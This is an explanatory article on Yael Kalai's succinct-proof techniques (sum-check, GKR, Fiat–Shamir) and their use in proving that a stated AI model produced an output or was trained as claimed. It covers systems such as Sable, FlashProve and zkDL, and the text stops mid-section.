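# Yael Tauman Kalai on proofs of correct AI inference and training

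## How a short proof can certify a long computation

Yael Tauman Kalai is a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how to check a long computation without repeating it. In the systems she works on, a powerful computer runs a program and returns the result with a short certificate. A far weaker computer then checks the certificate in a small fraction of the time the program took. So far, the main use has been in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023), Kalai predicted wider use as "untrusted machine learning algorithms, such as large language models" become more popular. In principle, such a certificate could let an outsider check that a company ran the AI model it said it ran.

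Kalai earned her doctorate at MIT under Shafi Goldwasser, spent more than a decade at Microsoft Research, and won the 2022 ACM Prize in Computing, chiefly for this line of work. She is a theorist, and she said on the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023) that she does not really know how to program, and that by the time engineers deploy her ideas, the result is "quite far removed" from her own work.

The problem goes back to the end of Kalai's doctorate in the early 2000s, when people had just started talking about cloud computing. A client pays a server for a computation that the client lacks the resources to repeat. The server may cheat to save money, or make an error. Kalai explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Cryptographer Who Ensures We Can Trust Our Computers* that the client wants a proof that the computation is correct, but proofs are typically long and weak devices cannot check long ones. Cryptographers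 call the server the prover and the client the verifier. If the computation takes T steps, the verifier's work should be far below T, ideally proportional to some power of the logarithm of T. Ordinary written proofs probably cannot achieve this for every computation.

Kalai uses chess to illustrate one way around the obstacle. Suppose a player wants to prove that she has a winning strategy from some position. A written proof must answer every possible line of play, so it grows exponentially. Instead, she can offer to play. Beating a grandmaster would be some evidence for her claim, and much stronger evidence than beating a weak opponent. An interactive proof uses the same idea, with the verifier sending random challenges and the prover answering them. Nobody can say how much a win against a grandmaster proves, but an interactive proof has a known soundness error, which is the probability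 that the verifier accepts a false claim.

Kalai uses a hundred-dollar bill to explain a drawback of interactive proofs. If the bill's owner can prove it is genuine only through a conversation, the person who receives it has no proof to show the next person. A bystander cannot tell whether the challenges were random or agreed on beforehand. The client would rather have a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), a single short message that certifies a long computation and that anyone can pass on. It is called an argument rather than a proof because a false one is possible, though producing it requires solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

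### One dot product, checked at a random point

The sum-check protocol is an interactive proof that a polynomial's values over many points add up to a claimed total. In *Lecture 20* of her MIT cryptography course, Kalai (2025) presents it as an important building block of many succinct proofs. A small example illustrates most of how it works. The dot product of the weights (1, 2) and the inputs (3, 4) is 1×3 + 2×4 = 11. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The integers modulo 97 form a finite field, a finite number system with exact arithmetic.

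1. Both parties turn each list into a polynomial. The polynomial 1 + X equals 1 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1, so it reproduces the weights. In the same way 3 + X reproduces the inputs. These polynomials are called extensions, because they also have values at the other 95 points of the field.
2. The prover multiplies the extensions and sends the result, g(X) = 3 + 4X + X².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, the claimed total.
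4. The verifier picks a random point, say 5, and computes g(5) = 3 + 20 + 25 = 48. From the original lists she computes the extensions at the same point, 6 and 8. Their product is also 48, so she accepts.

If the prover claims 12, the true g fails step 3, so he must send another polynomial h, of degree at most 2, with h(0) + h(1) = 12 modulo 97. The difference between h and g is then a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, so it is zero at no more than two points. One of his best choices is h(X) = 69 + 66X + 2X². It passes step 3, since 69 + 40 = 109, which is 12 modulo 97, and it agrees with g at the points 2 and 33. It differs from g at every other point, including 5, where its value is 61. A cheating prover therefore escapes detection at no more than 2 of the 97 points, a soundness error of about 2%.

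Longer lists need more rounds. Each binary digit of an entry's position gets its own variable, so a list of n entries has an extension in log₂(n) variables. In each round, the prover sums over all the later variables and sends a polynomial in the current one. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then fixes the variable at a random point, and the polynomial's value there becomes the new claim. If the previous claim is false, the prover must send a false polynomial to pass the check. The new claim is then also false, unless the random point is one of the at most two where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. A list of 1,024 entries takes ten rounds, which raises the soundness error to as much as 20/97, too high to be useful. Real systems therefore use far larger fields. With about 2¹²⁸ elements, the same ten rounds leave an error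 below one in 10³⁷.

This check alone saves the verifier no time. To compute the extensions at the random point, she must read both lists in full, and she could have computed the dot product in about the same time. Chaining many such checks saves time because she then needs to read the input only once.

### From the output back to the input

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the protocol now known by their initials, GKR. Earlier interactive proofs covered very general computations, but the prover's running time could be exponential in the length of the computation, and theorists pictured the prover as the wizard Merlin. The 2008 paper's title refers to "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because its protocol doesn't need such a powerful prover.

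GKR works on a computation written as a circuit, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each layer above the input consists of gates that add or multiply two values from the layer below. The dot product above is a circuit with two products, 3 and 8, under one addition. Kalai's notes begin with a naive check, in which the verifier asks for the two values that feed the output, tests that they produce it, picks one of them at random and repeats the check one layer down. A prover who claims 12 instead of 11 might say that the products are 3 and 9. If the verifier picks the 9, he can say that it came from 2 and 53, since 2×53 = 106, which is 9 modulo 97. She then catches him only if she picks the 53. Because she has to pick the false value at every layer, her chance of catching him is 1 in 4 here and 1 in 2ᴰ for a circuit of D layers, a guarantee Kalai calls "pathetic".

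The remedy is to question a whole layer at once. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 21*, sets the protocol out as follows.

1. The prover runs the circuit, records the value of every gate, and forms the extension of each layer's list of values. Call the extension for layer i Vᵢ, with layer 0 at the output.
2. The claimed output is a claim about one value of V₀.
3. Any value of Vᵢ is a sum over the gates p of layer i and the pairs of gates a, b in the layer beneath:

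   Vᵢ(z) = Σ χ(p, z) · [ADDᵢ(p, a, b) · (Vᵢ₊₁(a) + Vᵢ₊₁(b)) + MULTᵢ(p, a, b) · Vᵢ₊₁(a) · Vᵢ₊₁(b)]

Here ADDᵢ(p, a, b) is 1 if p is an addition gate fed by a and b, and 0 otherwise. MULTᵢ does the same for multiplication gates, and χ interpolates from the values at the gates' labels to the value at the point z.
4. The two parties run the sum-check protocol on this sum. At the end, the verifier must evaluate the bracketed expression at a random point, which requires the values of Vᵢ₊₁ at two points. The prover supplies both values. If the claim about layer i was false, at least one of these values is almost certainly false too.
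5. Each claim now leads to two, so there would be 2ᴰ claims after D layers. To prevent this, the verifier uses the same random challenges in the sum-checks for both claims, so that two claims about one layer lead to only two about the next. (The original protocol instead merges the two claims into one, at a random point on the line through their two points.)
6. At the bottom, the claim is about the input. The verifier knows the input, so she checks the claim herself.

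For example, a circuit with 100 layers of about a million gates each has roughly 100 million gates. The labels p, a and b have 20 binary digits each, so each layer takes 60 short rounds, and checking the whole circuit takes 6,000.

For a circuit with S gates, D layers and an input of length n, the prover's running time is polynomial in S. The verifier's is about n + D·polylog(S), where polylog(S) is a fixed power of the logarithm of S. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) credits Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler with later reducing the prover's running time further. Because the verifier's time grows with the number of layers, the verifier saves little on a computation that consists of one long sequence of dependent steps. The verifier's running time also depends on the wiring being regular enough to evaluate ADDᵢ and MULTᵢ from a short description,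 without reading the circuit gate by gate.

Nothing so far depends on cryptography. A prover with unlimited computing power still could not cheat GKR, except by luck.

### Secret data and the end of the conversation

The parties need hardness assumptions if they want more than this, such as keeping the weights secret. The verifier can then no longer compute the extension of the weights at her random point, as she did in step 4 of the dot product. Instead, the prover first sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that the extension of the committed weights has the value 6 at the point 5. Only the difficulty of a computational problem stops him from finding two sets of weights that fit the same commitment and switching between them.

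The plain protocol still reveals secrets. Anyone who sees 3 + 4X + X² can factor it into (1 + X)(3 + X) and recover both lists, though not their scaling or which list is which. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by revealing only that the statement is true. Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. On the ByteCast podcast, Kalai said that cryptographers can convert any proof, including her short ones, into a zero-knowledge proof at "pretty minimal overhead".

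The 6,000 exchanges are still a problem, because their record convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges. In sum-check and GKR the verifier contributes only random numbers, and in 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to replace her. The prover feeds everything he has sent so far into a hash function, a fixed public procedure whose output looks random, and uses the output as the next challenge. In the dot product example, he would hash the claim and the polynomial g, then use the result, modulo 97, instead of the verifier's 5. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the whole exchange alone.

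A live verifier gives a cheater one attempt, but the Fiat–Shamir transform lets him privately try one false polynomial after another until the hash lands on a point that suits him. With 97 points he would need around fifty attempts. A large field makes that search infeasible, but he might still find a way to exploit the hash function's inner workings. Cryptographers have argued about that possibility for more than twenty years.

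David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transform is secure if the hash function behaves like a source of pure randomness, which no real hash function does. In 2003 Goldwasser and Kalai constructed an interactive protocol that is secure with a live verifier but insecure after the transform, whichever hash function is used. The construction was artificial, and the cryptographer Ran Canetti said in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way." Engineers continued to use the transform widely.

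In 2021 Ruta Jawale, Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved that the transform is sound for both sum-check and GKR with a specially built hash function. They assumed only that learning with errors, the well-studied problem of solving linear equations with small random errors added, is sufficiently hard. Their theorem covers computations whose input the verifier knows. Statements about an input that only the prover knows are harder to handle. Jin, Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan built a SNARG for such statements in 2024 but could prove it sound for only some of them. A paper in the 2026 proceedings of the STOC conference extends the proof to all of them, but it needs a new assumption about which mathematical theorems are unprovable in a weak logical theory.

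In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the old worry applies to systems in use. They made a commercial GKR-type proof system, in which the prover commits to a secret input, certify false statements with any choice of hash function. Their method needs a specially built program, but that program can compute exactly the same results as an ordinary one. Polyhedra, the company behind the system, soon issued a patch. The known fixes require the program to be simpler than the hash function, which may be unacceptable for some applications. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the limitation to another common format for expressing computations.

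Experts disagree about how much this attack matters. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, expects no practical break and calls the situations "highly contrived". Justin Thaler, a specialist in these proof systems, told Quanta that he worries more about implementation bugs in the near term. Canetti thinks the attack is "probably" serious, because programmers rewrite code all the time and an attacker could slip in the malicious version. Much seems to depend on who writes the program. If the verifier or a standards body fixes it in advance, a prover has little opportunity to cheat. But a company that certifies its own software usually supplies both the program and the proof, and in that case Canetti's worry seems right.

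### The price

Kalai acknowledges that her certificates guarantee less than a mathematical proof, which cannot exist for a false statement. A fake certificate may exist, but anyone who found one could also solve some very hard problem, such as factoring a very large number. On ByteCast she offered a rough reason to believe that nobody can do this. If someone could, "probably the economy would've already crashed", because financial transactions depend on the same problem.

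Different proof systems rely on different hard problems. Many of those with the shortest certificates, among them Groth16 and the original version of PLONK, use commitments built on elliptic curves and are secure only if problems related to the discrete logarithm are hard. STARKs and similar systems use only hash functions, but their certificates are much longer. A newer group uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, in which it is hard to find short vectors. Learning with errors is also a lattice problem. Most of these systems also use the Fiat–Shamir transform, so any doubts about the transform apply to them too.

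A large quantum computer would be able to factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms, which would break every certificate that depends on elliptic curves. It has no comparable advantage against good hash functions. Kalai pointed out that quantum computers also undermine many security proofs. These proofs run an imagined attacker repeatedly to extract a solution to the underlying hard problem, which doesn't work with a quantum attacker because measuring its state destroys it. Cryptographers therefore have to redo the proofs as well as replace the broken assumptions.

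Cryptography now faces a threat besides quantum computers. On December 5, 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether elliptic-curve proof systems are affected. The companies did say that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. One of those standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, which is mildly good news for STARKs, although many proof systems use newer hash functions, such as Poseidon, that the standards do not include. The announcement also weakens Kalai's argument from the economy, because two companies had known of serious weaknesses for some time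 without the public noticing.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, for very large instances, solves certain problems on structured lattices much faster than anyone had thought possible. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest standard parameters. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who use the standards to change nothing for now. The 2021 theorem on GKR assumes the unstructured version of learning with errors. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Proof systems that use structured lattices for speed choose their own parameters, so their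 designers will have to redo the estimates.

A hardness belief can also be proved false with no practical effect. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store.

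When an assumption fails in practice, a certificate is still good evidence if someone checked it while forgery was infeasible. A certificate that first appears later is worthless unless its owner can show that it existed before then. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody outside the two companies can yet say when forgery became feasible for the algorithms concerned.

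## Proving that a specified model produced an output

A person who sends a prompt to a hosted model can't tell which model wrote the reply. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the reply. A proof of inference would rule out both. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the exact claim to be proved as y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the model F with weights W, given the prompt x and the random seed r, produced the reply y.

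A model computes only probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the server then uses the seed to draw one at random. If the server alone chose the seed, its operator could try many and keep the reply they liked best, so in Solberg's system, also called Sable, the client contributes to the seed. The proof then takes five steps.

1. Before answering any prompts, the provider publishes a commitment to W. This happens once per model.
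2. The server runs the model on x with seed r and returns y.
3. The prover works back from the reply to the prompt, layer by layer, as in GKR. Sum-check covers the matrix multiplications, which are large collections of dot products. For rounding, exponentials and other steps that are not additions or multiplications, he shows that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table.
4. Each layer leaves a claim about the extension of its weights at a random point. The prover shows that the committed weights really have that value there.
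5. The verifier checks all of this against x, y, r and the commitment. She never needs the weights themselves.

A company that keeps its weights secret also needs the proof to be zero-knowledge. Sable's proofs are not, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights.

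The proof concerns the committed weights, and someone still has to establish that they belong to the promised model. Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample* that "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name". If the weights are public, anyone can easily check them by recomputing Sable's commitment from the published files. If they are secret, the client learns only that the provider used the same weights as last time. An evaluator could test the model once and demand proofs against the same commitment, which would tie later replies to the model it tested. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) also showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof doesn't establish that the provider did as much computation as the model's declared size suggests.

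### What a full proof costs

In 2024 the state of the art was zkLLM, which proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. The fastest systems of 2026 process tokens 17 to 43 times as fast, on models that are mostly larger. The table gives figures from Solberg, Gong and colleagues and from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which reports early results from the start-up Attestable. Each system ran on a single graphics processor (GPU).

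| System | Model | GPU | Tokens per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2.6 | about 200 KB |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 to 77 | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | H100 | about 111 | 18.8 MB |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 134.8 MiB |

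Newer hardware explains part of the gain. The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only one new token, the one most likely to follow the window, and it doesn't check random sampling. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, as well as the sampling and the decision to stop. However, a computer has checked the mathematical proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, though FlashProve's developers have only tested the programs that implement the protocol.

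zkLLM has the smallest proofs because it uses elliptic curves, while FlashProve and Sable use hash functions. Checking times also vary a lot. Attestable's verifier needs 157 to 648 milliseconds. Sable's needs 19 seconds on one processor core, about ten times as long as the GPU took to run the model, though the verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

Sable takes roughly ten times as long to prove a token as a busy server takes to write one, and 70 times as long as the server takes to read one. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Sable proves a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, or 23 milliseconds per token. With 32 users at once, the server writes a token every 2.3 milliseconds, and it reads a prompt at about 0.3 milliseconds per token. With a single user, the same server takes 37 milliseconds to write a token, which is longer than the proof takes per token, because the model writes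 tokens one at a time and leaves much of the GPU idle, while the prover handles them all together.

In Solberg's own tests, which consist almost entirely of reading, the prover overhead is 41 to 50. The overhead is about 90 when measured against a faster, conventional version of the model. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 for FlashProve.

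At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. That is probably too much to add to every chatbot reply, but little for a disputed medical or legal answer. Gong and colleagues point out that the provider can reply at once and later produce proofs only for the replies that an auditor selects.

### Proving only a sample of the layers

An auditor can reduce the proving work further by asking for a proof of only part of the computation. Lim and Yong divide a run into chunks of a few operations each. The server commits to the values at every boundary between chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which contain the prompt and the reply.

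On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of the 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all 47. Lim and Yong also ran the scheme on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using ordinary processors and 2 terabytes of memory. They proved 5 of 163 chunks in 21 minutes and checked the 4.34 MiB proof in 46 seconds. A full Sable proof for a model half the size of that Llama 2 model takes a minute and a half, so the choice of hardware and proof system can matter more than sampling.

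The saving comes with a much weaker guarantee. The audit picked three of its five chunks at random from the 161 in the middle, so if exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. An even chance of catching the same fault requires 37 independent audits, and a 95% chance requires 160. Sampling can therefore deter a provider who regularly cuts corners, but it does little against one who falsifies a single important answer.

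The server must also not be able to influence the sample. If a hash of its own commitments determines which chunks it has to prove, it can alter a false boundary and try again until the sample misses the fault. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong propose that the auditor or a public source of randomness supply the challenge after the server has registered its commitments.

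### Why rounding makes proofs expensive

Models run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest, so the result can depend on the order of operations. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. As a result, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that programmers usually can't control, so two runs of one model on one prompt may differ slightly. If the difference changes one token, every later token may change too.

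Two values in a finite field are either equal or not, and there is no useful measure of how close they are. Modulo 97, for example, adding 1 to 96 gives 0. An honest server that rounded differently from the prover's rule would therefore fail the check, just as a dishonest one would.

Most designers solve this by changing the model. Sable replaces the model with an integer version in which a fixed rule determines every rounding step, and the server must run that version for its customers. The prover must show that it followed each rule, which takes about 108 billion table lookups for 4,096 tokens. It must also show that no intermediate value exceeded the field's range and wrapped around, because that could make a wrong sum appear correct, as when 2×53 counted as 9 in the circuit example.

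The integer version performs slightly worse than the original. Its most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is 81.8%, down from 83.2%. With 32 users, it generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. These losses seem tolerable, since many providers already serve compressed models, as long as customers know which version the proof covers.

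Reproducible arithmetic also permits a check that takes less computation overall. If the server records its hardware, software versions and the number of requests it processed together, a second party can rerun even a floating-point model and compare the results bit for bit. That party must have the weights and repeat the whole computation, which Kalai's certificates are meant to avoid.

### A sum-check that tolerates small errors

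Kalai helped develop an alternative that leaves the rounding in place. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2025) adapts the sum-check protocol to numbers that are only approximately right. Kalai wrote the paper with Dor Bitan, Zachary DeStefano, Shafi Goldwasser, Yuval Ishai and Justin Thaler, and it appeared at the EUROCRYPT conference in 2026.

The prover now claims that a sum is close to some value, and Δ denotes the error in his claim. The verifier tests whether two numbers differ by at most a tolerance δ, rather than whether they are equal. She halves δ after each round because each round halves the number of terms left to add. She picks her random points from the unit circle, the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero.

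The true value of the dot product from the previous section is 11, and its polynomial is g(X) = 3 + 4X + X². Let δ be 0.01. Suppose an honest prover claims 11.001 because of rounding. He sends g, and the verifier finds that g(0) + g(1) = 11, which is within 0.01 of the claim. g also agrees with the value she computes from the lists at her random point, so she accepts.

Suppose a cheat claims 12. He needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add to about 12, and might send g(X) + 0.2(1 + X)², whose values there are 3.2 and 8.8. The verifier then compares this polynomial with g at a random point on the circle, with the tolerance halved to 0.005. At the point i, the two differ by 0.4, which is 80 times the tolerance. They differ by less than the tolerance only near −1, on about 5% of the circle, so the cheat has about a 5% chance of passing. A better choice of polynomial raises that chance to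 about 7%.

In the exact protocol, the cheat could succeed at two points at most. Here he only has to come close, which he can do along a whole arc. To limit the length of such arcs, Bitan and colleagues use Remez inequalities, results from approximation theory which imply that a low-degree polynomial cannot be large at one point and tiny almost everywhere else. In this example, the inequalities limit the cheat's chance of success to about 9%.

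The cap depends on the ratio δ/Δ, because multiplying every number in the example by ten would change nothing. If the verifier makes δ a hundred times smaller, the cheat's first polynomial works on only 0.5% of the circle. The protocol also works with random points on a line segment, but the guarantees are weaker because a segment, unlike a circle, has ends, and a polynomial can stay small along most of the segment and grow sharply near one of them.

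For a sum over v binary variables of a polynomial with degree d in each, and N possible random points, the soundness error is at most roughly

vd/N + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/2d)

The first term comes from the exact protocol. The second comes from allowing a tolerance, and it grows quickly with the number of rounds. A cheating prover can now shrink its error a little in every round until it fits within the tolerance, so it no longer needs a single lucky round. The formula is loose for small cases and gives 75% for the dot product.

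Long sums therefore need a very small δ. For two lists of about a billion numbers each, Bitan and colleagues calculate that Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ to reduce the soundness error to one half, and 2²²⁷ times δ to reduce it below one in a billion. An honest prover must compute the sum to within about δ, so he needs at least 111 more bits of precision than the verifier's conclusion has. Single precision has 24 bits. Software can combine several hardware numbers into a more precise one, and they expect the prover to need this precision for relatively few operations. Still, he can't reuse the rounded values from the model's ordinary run.

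The Fiat–Shamir transform makes matters worse because it lets a cheating prover retry each round in private. Security then depends on the prover's chance of cheating successfully in a single round. In exact sum-check that chance is tiny. In the approximate version over the unit circle, a protocol with r rounds and soundness error ε has an error of about ε^(2/r) in each round. With 30 rounds and an ε of one in a billion, the error per round is about one in four, so a cheating prover needs only a few attempts per round and can forge the whole proof almost immediately. Bitan and colleagues describe a strategy that nearly achieves this bound, so a better analysis won't remove the problem.

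More precision would help, but by the authors' formula the billion-number example would need a gap of roughly 7,700 bits to meet the usual standard of 2¹²⁸ attempts. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would work without extra precision. If they are right, about 1,900 copies would be enough, given a one-in-four chance per round to start with. For now, the approximate protocol looks much better suited to an auditor who sends live challenges than to a certificate that customers can pass on.

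The paper leaves three large pieces of work undone. It does not extend the analysis from single sums to GKR, which a proof of a whole model would need. It has no commitment scheme that stays sound when values are approximate, so a provider could not yet use the method with secret weights. It also does not implement the protocol. In its worked application, which is much simpler than a language model, a data owner proves that two datasets held by two hospitals are nearly uncorrelated.

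In November 2026, Das and colleagues supplied the first piece, an approximate version of GKR for layered circuits. The original GKR merges its two claims about a layer at a point that usually lies off the unit circle, where the error bounds no longer hold. Their version keeps each claim at its own point and checks a random combination of the two. They also set the tolerances backward from the input, so that a large error in the output can't shrink to nothing by the time the check reaches the input. Another of their constructions reduces the interaction to one message each way without Fiat–Shamir, but only the verifier who sent the challenge can rely on the answer.

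Their prover needs only about S log S operations for a circuit with S gates, not counting the operations needed to run the circuit itself. But the precision they prove sufficient grows with the circuit's depth times log S. For 100 layers and a hundred billion gates, that product alone is about 3,700, so the numbers would probably be thousands of bits long. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so proving a model's output would require approximating its exponentials and divisions with polynomials, which would add error and depth.

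Kalai has given no public figure for how much computation a proof of a model's output takes, or how far that amount would have to fall. She sees her job as laying the foundations and expects others to make them efficient. So far, the people building provers for large models have chosen exact arithmetic, and all four systems in the table depend on it.

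## Proving that a model was trained as claimed

A proof of inference shows that a reply came from committed weights, but not where those weights came from. On ACM ByteCast in 2023, Kalai suggested that short proofs could show that too. For example, she said, if people don't trust OpenAI, the company could add "a little proof" that its huge model results from running a neural net on a stated body of data. She stressed that the neural net is "very small", apparently meaning that the training program is short compared with the model it produces. She did not describe how to construct such a proof or say how much computation it would take.

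Her suggestion becomes a precise claim once it names everything that affects the result:

W_T = Train(P, W₀, D, s)

P is the training code, including settings such as the learning rate. W₀ is the starting weights, D the committed dataset, s the random seed, and W_T the weights after T updates. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition but leaves out the starting weights and the seed, which both matter. A company could train a model on forbidden data, present the result as its starting weights, and then prove a short run on permitted data from there. For a model trained from scratch, the code should therefore generate W₀ from the seed. For a model that adapts a public one, the verifier can check W₀ against the published weights.

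### From one update to a whole run

Training repeats one kind of update many times. Suppose a model has the weights (1, 2) from the earlier dot product, receives the input (3, 4) and predicts 11. The right answer is 10, so the error is 1. Multiplying the error by each input gives the gradient, (3, 4), which measures how strongly each weight affects the error. With a learning rate of 0.02, the program subtracts 0.06 and 0.08, so the weights become (0.94, 1.92) and the prediction falls to 10.5. The update uses only additions and multiplications. If the prover stores the weights in hundredths, 100 and 200 become 94 and 192, and he can do all the arithmetic in a large enough finite field.

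For a real model, the proof goes as follows.

1. Before training, the company publishes its commitments to the dataset and the starting weights.
2. For each update, the prover shows that the examples used are the ones that the seed selects from the committed dataset.
3. He proves the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, in the same way as a proof of inference.
4. He proves the backward pass, which works from the error back through the layers to find the gradient for every weight. Most of it is matrix multiplication, so sum-check applies again.
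5. He proves that the update rule turns these gradients into the new weights, and commits to them.
6. The next update must start from that commitment.

An outsider doesn't want to check millions of these proofs one by one. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system in which each new proof shows that the latest update was computed correctly and that the previous proof is valid, so the last proof covers the whole training history. The company doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

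If the proofs in this recursion use the Fiat–Shamir transform, the program has to compute the hash function to check an earlier proof. This seems to rule out the known fixes for the 2025 attack.

In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover instead records many updates, stacks their matrices, and proves the whole stack together, without following the order of training. With 1,024 updates in a stack, the proving time per update fell from 49 seconds to 0.86, and the checking time from 46 seconds to 0.19.

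How much the outsider learns depends on the system. In zkDL, both parties agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of updates and the learning rate, while the data and weights stay secret. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows the outsider short digests, some numerical budgets and whether the run kept to a stated policy. It hides the examples, the gradients and, if the company wishes, which dataset entries it used. A company that swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes a setting has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

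### Results so far

Researchers have proved complete updates only for small networks. The zkDL experiments used a network with about 10 million parameters, trained on small colour photographs in batches of 64. Proving each update takes 0.86 seconds, so proving 1,024 updates, slightly more than one pass through the training images, takes about 15 minutes. The proof and commitments total about 9 kB per update. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove each update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

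Work on language models has focused on fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computation needed by freezing the original weights and training a few small matrices beside them. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a system also called VeriLoRA to prove single LoRA updates, each on one example, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The table also includes figures that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* for the 2025 fine-tuning system described above.

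| System | Model | Proving time per update | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 10 million parameters, all trained | 0.86 s | 0.19 s |
| zkLoRA (2025) | 3 to 13 billion, LoRA only | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | size not stated, LoRA only | 17 to 31 s | under 0.2 s |

The zkLoRA commitments alone take up 136 to 233 MB per update. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, which comes to about 2.9 terabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. It can do this on an 80 GB GPU only because it handles one layer at a time. At the slowest rate in the table, 10,000 updates would take one GPU about three months.

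So far, these proofs are more useful for secrecy than for saving time. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a zkLoRA update takes about a thousand times as long as the update itself, which must therefore take at most a quarter of a second. Checking the proof takes about 15 times as long as the update, so a verifier who had the data and the weights could save time by repeating the update instead. For the proof to save her time, the prover has to combine many updates into one certificate, as Kaizen and the later fine-tuning system do.

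A regulator may care less about the updates than about which data went into the model. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks about her hospital's breast cancer patients and wants an answer from a model trained on that hospital's records. The system links the model to a dataset that an authority has signed, and it produces a proof in less than a second because it skips the training steps. The paper describes the result as "statistical guarantees" that the model had seen the data. These guarantees are much weaker than a proof of training, and in particular they seem to provide little evidence that the company used no other data.

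*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, ZkAudit, in which the company first proves that its committed weights resulted from training on its committed dataset. An auditor can then request further calculations on the committed material, such as a search for a particular book. This gives the regulator a better answer than ZKPROV does, but someone has to pay for the proof of training.

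### The size of a full training run

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

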